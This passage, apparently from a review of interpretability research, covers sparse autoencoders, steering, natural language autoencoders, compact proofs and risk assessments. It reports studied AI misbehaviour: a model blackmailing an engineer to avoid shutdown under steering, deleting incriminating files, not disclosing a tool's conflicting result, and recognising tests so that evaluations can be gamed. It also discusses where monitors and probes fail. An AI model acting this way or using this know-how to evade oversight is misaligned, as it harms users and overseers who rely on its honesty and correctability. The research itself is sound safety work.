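| Scenarios | How often the model normally mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with steering |
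|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented scenarios meant to tempt the model, all 14 vectors made it mention tests less often, but most produced misaligned actions in only 1–5% of scenarios or none. Ten randomly chosen latents of the same length produced no misaligned actions, so the misconduct wasn't simply the result of changing the activations by that amount. Even with the most effective vector, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the same scenarios.

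The latents had no clear advantage over the contrast vectors. In longer simulated conversations, one latent and one contrast vector each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Steering with a contrast vector also led the model to delete incriminating files in a scenario where it had previously refused. The SAE was more useful for showing what had changed during training.

The experiment doesn't show how the vectors change the model's behaviour. They may combine recognition of tests with something closer to ethical restraint, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the latents refer to good or bad conduct. In an earlier version of the model, the natural activity of four of the latents only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. So although the vectors can change the model's behaviour, they account for little of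 its normal variation.

Anthropic reports that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

### Latents as detectors

Latents have done worse at detecting a concept that researchers have already chosen. In the test by Smith and colleagues on detecting harmful requests, no single latent could separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training examples. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The test also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it.

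The latents helped Smith and colleagues discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. They corrected this before comparing the methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested what SAEs add to the methods researchers already have. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. When they added SAE probes to the five ordinary methods, they chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and the average test result fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, although one might expect a small set of readable latents to help in these conditions.

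A latent labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms distinguished English sentences that mentioned them from those that didn't almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. The latent responded to the English words, so its label was too general.

An earlier Anthropic study that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, their SAE probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline could use the whole text too, the SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

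In one unusual case, a single latent did better than an ordinary probe. Many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset had the wrong label, according to a majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a latent that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than the probe did. The probe had learned from the faulty labels, while using a single latent leaves little room to learn such mistakes.

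Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs dating from October 2023 to December 2024, and the newer ones did not clearly change these results.

### Latents as controls

SAEs also did badly in the first large comparison of steering methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer examined. The concepts came from the descriptions of existing SAE latents, so each one nominally had a matching latent. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

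The benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of them gets 0. A method therefore can't do well by forcing the concept into nonsense. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than the difference in means, a vector from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. This vector was also among the best methods for detecting concepts, and SAEs again did worse.

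Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly overturned the steering result without training a new SAE. They suspected that the automatic descriptions of latents had caused that result, so they relabelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. A latent became a candidate for "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and few in other posts. They dropped candidates that scored poorly on an existing measure of how well a latent steers, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one.

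The chosen latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But their test favors SAEs in another respect, because it uses only concepts for which they had found a good latent. It shows that some latents steer well if researchers can identify them, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept someone wants to control.

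### Why recognising a concept differs from changing it

A direction can be excellent for detecting a concept and poor for changing it. Suppose a text's anger has strength s and its formality has strength d, and two neurons store them as

n₁ = s + d

n₂ = d

The best detector of anger is the direction (1, −1), which computes n₁ − n₂ and gives s however formal the text is. But steering by adding (1, −1) raises n₁ by 1 and lowers n₂ by 1. Formality becomes d − 1 and anger becomes s + 2, so the text gets less formal as well as angrier. Adding (1, 0) would change anger alone, but that direction is a worse detector because n₁ also responds to formality.

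If angry and calm texts are equally formal on average, the difference in means points along (1, 0), which is the right direction for steering. For a similar reason, Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE's decoder directions, rather than its encoder directions, as its representations of features.

Steering can also fail because the model doesn't depend on the unit. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small's activations in the indirect object task and found latents that each responded strongly to one name. Ablation reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 from its normal 3.73. But with fifteen of these latents ablated together, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. Latents that distinguished names more sharply tended to have less effect on the answer (correlation −0.56). When the prompts changed, the latents often remained active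 but lost much of their influence. This is a small experiment on an old model, but it shows why a latent that still responds to the right inputs may no longer work for steering.

A latent affects the output through the later latents it connects to, so those connections might show which behaviour it can change. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports preliminary evidence for this. Two latents in a cross-layer transcoder were active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Both seemed to represent green, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

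The researchers then listed the later latents that each of the two latents influenced, giving more weight to connections between latents that are often active together. The latent that changed the answer connected to latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second latent connected to latents for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, so the researchers predicted that it would matter when the model was asked for one of these codes. They asked for the code for green, and suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

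They tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the latents by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right latent first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
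| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a fall from 0.446 to 0.355 would move the right latent from an average position of 2.8 to 2.4. The gain is modest and there were only ten groups, but the usual descriptions were barely better than chance.

The researchers also applied the method in a safety test where Claude Haiku 4.5 can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Several latents seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Steering towards that latent made the model blackmail the engineer, but steering towards any of the others did not. An auditor who had picked a latent by its label could easily have concluded that desperation has no effect on this behaviour.

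### Explanations in sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which use text in place of a dictionary of latents. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few short passages. Another, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from this description alone. Both begin as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on text summaries, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The descriptions they studied captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 30–40% after the first stage of training.

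Researchers can edit a description's text, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and use the difference between the two activations as a steering vector, though they can't ablate a description as they would a latent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to revisit a well-known finding from attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the same point also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words such as "carrot", and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit"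 and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the edited version had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The descriptions alone suggested that the model had a plan, but an intervention worked much better when earlier causal work had shown where to make it.

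In another case, researchers used an attribution graph to check the descriptions. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The graph showed that latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem, and that the model drew on both results but more strongly on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

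### How often the sentences are wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each description's claims about the input text and check them against that text. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history referred to a historical source that does not appear in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

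The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results varied too much to identify individual false claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers then tested whether the two models had developed a private code. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

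All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers therefore tested claims about suspicion by checking whether the descriptions changed when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if any description referred to a test.

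By this measure, 4% of ordinary coding sessions were suspicious. Both of those sessions were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Steering the model towards or away from recognising tests moved the rate in the expected direction. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences could be noise.

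These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. If one description in 100 mentioned a test, a sample of 50 would include at least one such description about 40% of the time, and a sample of ten about 10%. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail scenario, it found less suspicion than the model expressed openly, and even the descriptions of tokens next to an open remark about testing didn't mention testing.

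### Which uses tolerated gaps

Natural language autoencoders helped with the hidden objective from the auditing game. Agents that could read the descriptions identified the cause even without access to the training data, which agents with SAEs had not reliably done. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. The autoencoder began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had some knowledge of the invented documents even though its training text didn't include them. The descriptions didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

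The choice of layer again mattered. The researchers used a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had previously found a latent for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer often included references to particular habits but never to reward models. An auditor who had looked only at that later layer would have found the habits but missed their cause.

Incomplete descriptions worked well for suggesting explanations that researchers could check another way. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for faulty training data and found it. False details in the descriptions did little harm because the evidence came from the data. The descriptions may not have been necessary, though, since this is one of the cases where Claude Opus could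 guess the cause without them.

Anthropic's auditors use SAEs in a similar way, according to the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They start with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important latents that were active. They can then use these latents to monitor other conversations or build attribution graphs. But even a short conversation can produce thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Averaging the activations over a whole turn before training the SAE gives a much shorter list. A language model judge chose this list as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with the shorter list, compared with 95% with ordinary latents. Someone looking for a lead may accept that loss of detail.

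Gaps in a unit mattered more when researchers used the unit itself for detection or steering. A detector that misses French sentences will miss them however good its label looks, and adjusting a latent for green won't change an answer that doesn't depend on it. In the steering cases, researchers got better results from knowing which layer held the plan, or which later latents a unit affected, even without knowing the whole mechanism.

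## Finding a problem and ruling one out

In most of the cases where incomplete units helped, researchers were trying to find something, such as a hidden objective or the cause of an odd habit. The teams in Anthropic's auditing game knew that there was something to find. Before releasing a model, developers also want to know that certain things are absent, such as a tendency to sabotage its overseers. If a researcher finds a suspicious latent, changes it and sees the behaviour change as predicted, that is good evidence that a mechanism exists, whatever the rest of the model does. But a search that finds nothing suspicious may have missed a mechanism in a part of the model that the units don't cover.

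### What the unexplained part can do

Suppose a coding assistant warns users about a security flaw whenever an internal score is above zero. The score is u + r, where u comes from units that researchers have identified and r comes from everything else in the model. On ordinary code the score has a variance of 1, and the units explain 95% of it, so r is typically about 0.2 above or below zero. But r also includes a mechanism that subtracts 5 whenever the code mentions a certain company, which happens in one file in a million. For a serious flaw with u = 3, the score is normally close to 3, so the assistant gives a warning. If the file mentions the company, the score is about −2 and the assistant gives no warning.

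The rare mechanism contributes only 0.0025% of the variance, so the researchers could improve their units until they explained 99.99% and still miss it. Testing would probably miss it too, since a random sample of 10,000 files has only about a 1% chance of including one that mentions the company. If the assistant passes all 10,000 tests, the researchers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one file in 3,300. That low rate matters little if an attacker knows the company's name and can add it to any file.

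Anyone who finds one of these files can show that the mechanism exists, for example by resetting r to its usual value and seeing the warning return. To rule out such a mechanism, researchers have to know something about r on every possible file, but they don't have to explain r completely. A proof that r always stays above −3 would guarantee a warning about this flaw, even if nobody understood the rest of the model. This is useful because fully understanding a large model may be impossible. Neither the share of variance explained nor an SAE's average reconstruction error can establish such a limit on r, because a low average error allows large errors on rare inputs.

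### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive limits of this kind from an understanding of a network. They judged a proof by its length, meaning the computation needed to carry it out, and by how close its guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy. Proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time is trivial, and with enough computing power, running it on every input gives its exact accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to prove an accuracy close to the exact one with far less computation.

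The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as 45. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the path that bypasses the head contributes very little.

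There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. One of the shorter proofs checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network that is correct on the relevant simple sequences must also be correct on the more varied ones. Other, even shorter proofs treat numbers well below the largest as interchangeable and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

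| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the path around the head, with a careful limit on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same approximation, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | Under 0.001% |

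The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst effect the unexplained parts could have. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it replaces the values of those parts with the ones that would reduce accuracy the most. The adversary in parameter decomposition also searches for damaging changes, but a search can only show that the worst possible damage is at least as bad as what it found. It can't rule out something worse, as a proof must.

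The worst case used in a proof can be far worse than anything the network does. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the same number y. When y is 1, the first part contributes 5 and the second −5. When y is 2, the first contributes −5 and the second 5. Their sum is always 0. But if a proof bounds each part separately, its worst case is −5 from both, a total of −10 that no input produces. Someone who knows that both parts depend on y can avoid this problem by bounding them together. Gross and colleagues used a trick based on this idea in the 70.2% proof, and without it the guarantee was only 34.9%.

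They found a harder version of the problem inside the attention head, which multiplies several matrices together. They could approximate each matrix closely by a very simple one, but they didn't know how the small errors would combine. They had to assume the worst case, an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which left them with no useful guarantee. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs will get harder as networks get deeper, even when researchers have correctly identified the main mechanism.

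The method has an advantage over the usual tests of a circuit, because a mistaken or incomplete explanation weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues usually found stronger guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The gap between 70.2% and 99.92% therefore partly measures what the explanation leaves out, and is not evidence that the network fails more often than it does in tests.

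Even 95.3% is a weak result for ruling out rare behaviour, though, because the proof doesn't exclude wrong answers on about 790,000 sequences. Researchers would need to define a particular kind of failure formally and then prove that it never happens. Defining the failure is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but much harder for deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for grading any causal explanation, however researchers arrived at it, and cite follow-up work from 2024 and 2025. Gross and colleagues tried the method only on a toy task, in transformers without MLPs.

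### Estimates without guarantees

Because the worst case is often so pessimistic, Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for estimates of what a network typically does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is working on such estimates. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has not managed to fully understand one with 432, despite substantial effort.

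For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. For a network that chooses between ten answers, 10% is a very crude estimate of this kind. ARC asks whether an estimate is at least as accurate as one made by testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

The smallest network that ARC discusses has ten parameters and receives two numbers. Its task is to find the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. The network multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. The coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls into. In four regions, their relative sizes guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can fail only when the two numbers are very close.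 From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples.

ARC also has a stricter standard, surprise accounting, which it uses to define full understanding. It adds the number of bits of information about the weights that an explanation requires us to check to any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. A yes-or-no fact counts as one bit, and a match to within one part in 2,048 counts as 11, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. For the ten-parameter network, the explanation used 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for the regions where one coefficient had to be larger, and 22 for the two near-matches. Little surprise remained, so the total was about 40. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no higher than the number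 of bits of optimisation used to select the network, and ARC thinks 40 is plausibly low enough. In a much deeper network, checking every region would use far more bits than the weights contain, so an exhaustive list wouldn't count as full understanding.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One keeps the largest number seen before the latest one, and another records by how much the latest number exceeds it. If the list begins 3, 5, 2, the first neuron takes the values 0, 3, 5 and the second takes 3, 2, 0. A third records how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. The other two make the same comparison but leave one of the recent numbers out of the search for the largest. When the number left out is the largest, the search finds the second-largest instead. ARC extended this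 idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

The analysis produced several readable neurons and a method that works, which most researchers would call good progress. But most of the remaining 11 neurons have many connections and no explanation, and ARC couldn't account for the errors in its approximations, so it can't explain from the weights why the trained network's accuracy is 95.3% rather than 90% or 99%. A safety investigator would most want to know about the network's failures, which may come largely from the unexplained part.

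Random testing is hard to beat on this network, because a thousand random lists are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC would regard a method that did as well by deduction as a major breakthrough, and Hilton (2026) still described this target as surprisingly difficult in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. One use ARC has in mind for deductive methods is estimating the probability of very rare events, which random testing does much less well. A developer who couldn't prove that the coding assistant always gives a warning might at least learn whether it fails once in a million files or once in a trillion. But an estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing, so it doesn't rule out the failure as a proof would.

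ARC thinks that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This seems right if the goal is to explain everything. But difficulty may not grow steadily with size, because very small networks may be unusually compressed. The trained network does the task with 16 neurons, while ARC's more readable version uses 22.

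### Deciding which details to ignore

Compact proofs become weak when nobody knows how small errors combine. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to solve this problem with renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to decide which small-scale details they can ignore. To study a magnet, for example, they might average over small blocks of atoms, rewrite the theory in terms of the blocks, and repeat the process with larger blocks. Some details become more important at each step and others less. Suppose two details both start with an influence of 0.1. If the first detail's influence halves at each step and the second's doubles, they will be about 0.003 and 3.2 after five steps, so only the first detail is safe to ignore.

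Greenspan and colleagues want a similar way to simplify a network's features, with a limit on the influence of whatever the simplification discards. They compare this to feature splitting in SAEs, for example when a latent for scientists splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Researchers already choose how much detail to keep when they set a dictionary size, but usually without knowing which distinctions the network makes. Greenspan and colleagues think the finest units in an explanation should correspond to the finest structure the network has learned.

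It isn't obvious how to do this in a network. Physicists can group atoms that are close together because these usually interact most strongly. In a network, "close" could refer to neighbouring words, related examples in the data or similar activations, and these would lead to different groupings. Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that trained networks have natural scales, but expect that researchers will have to discover them. They promise "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" for when fine detail is safe to ignore. A diagnostic could help researchers spot an unreliable simplification, but it wouldn't prove that a behaviour is absent. The proposal is a research agenda, and it has to deal with details that matter only on rare inputs. In the coding example, the company's name would have almost no influence when averaged over ordinary files, but it determines the output when it appears.

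### A claim about current models

Developers can't wait for such methods before deciding whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. The coding assistant's flaw is closer to what the report calls context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances. For this kind, Anthropic claims instead that the expected harm is low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

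Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. They judged Anthropic's argument as a whole, so their verdict doesn't show how strong the interpretability evidence was.

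We don't need to understand a model's internals to argue that it isn't capable enough to do harm, because a harmful plan does no harm if the model can't carry it out, whether or not anyone could have found the plan. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic warns that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR's earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) relied partly on the fact that people had used the model for weeks without major incidents. Such use exposes a model to many more situations than its developers could invent, but it is still a sample and provides little evidence about a behaviour that needs an opportunity the model hasn't yet had.

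### Combining partial methods

Researchers who favour pragmatic methods can reply that no single method has to rule out a problem by itself. A probe might miss a deceptive model that a behavioural test catches, and monitoring might catch one that gets past both. Anthropic's argument about pervasive misalignment has this form. It rests on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how the current models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic says each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely".

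The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they fail on the same models. Suppose four methods each miss one dangerous model in five. If their failures are independent, all four will miss only one dangerous model in 625. Now suppose that one dangerous model in ten has a problem that none of the methods can detect. Each method could still miss one in five overall, but all four together would miss about one in ten. Adding a fifth method that also can't detect the problem would hardly help.

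There are several reasons to expect some overlap. A model that recognises tests may behave well in every behavioural evaluation, and Anthropic acknowledges that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Probes, SAEs and descriptions of activations in words look like different methods, but researchers often apply them to the same model on the same prompts. If a mechanism is inactive on all those prompts, none of these methods will find its effects in the activations. A method that starts from the weights could in principle find the mechanism, which is a reason to value parameter decomposition even if its units are no easier to read. But a version that decomposes only what the model uses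 on chosen inputs would have the same blind spot.

Researchers can partly measure how often methods miss the same problems by planting known problems in models, as Anthropic did for the auditing game, and recording which ones each method misses. If a probe and a behavioural test rarely miss the same problem, using both is much more effective than one would expect from their separate scores. However, this measurement covers only the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant, and problems that arise on their own may be hidden differently.
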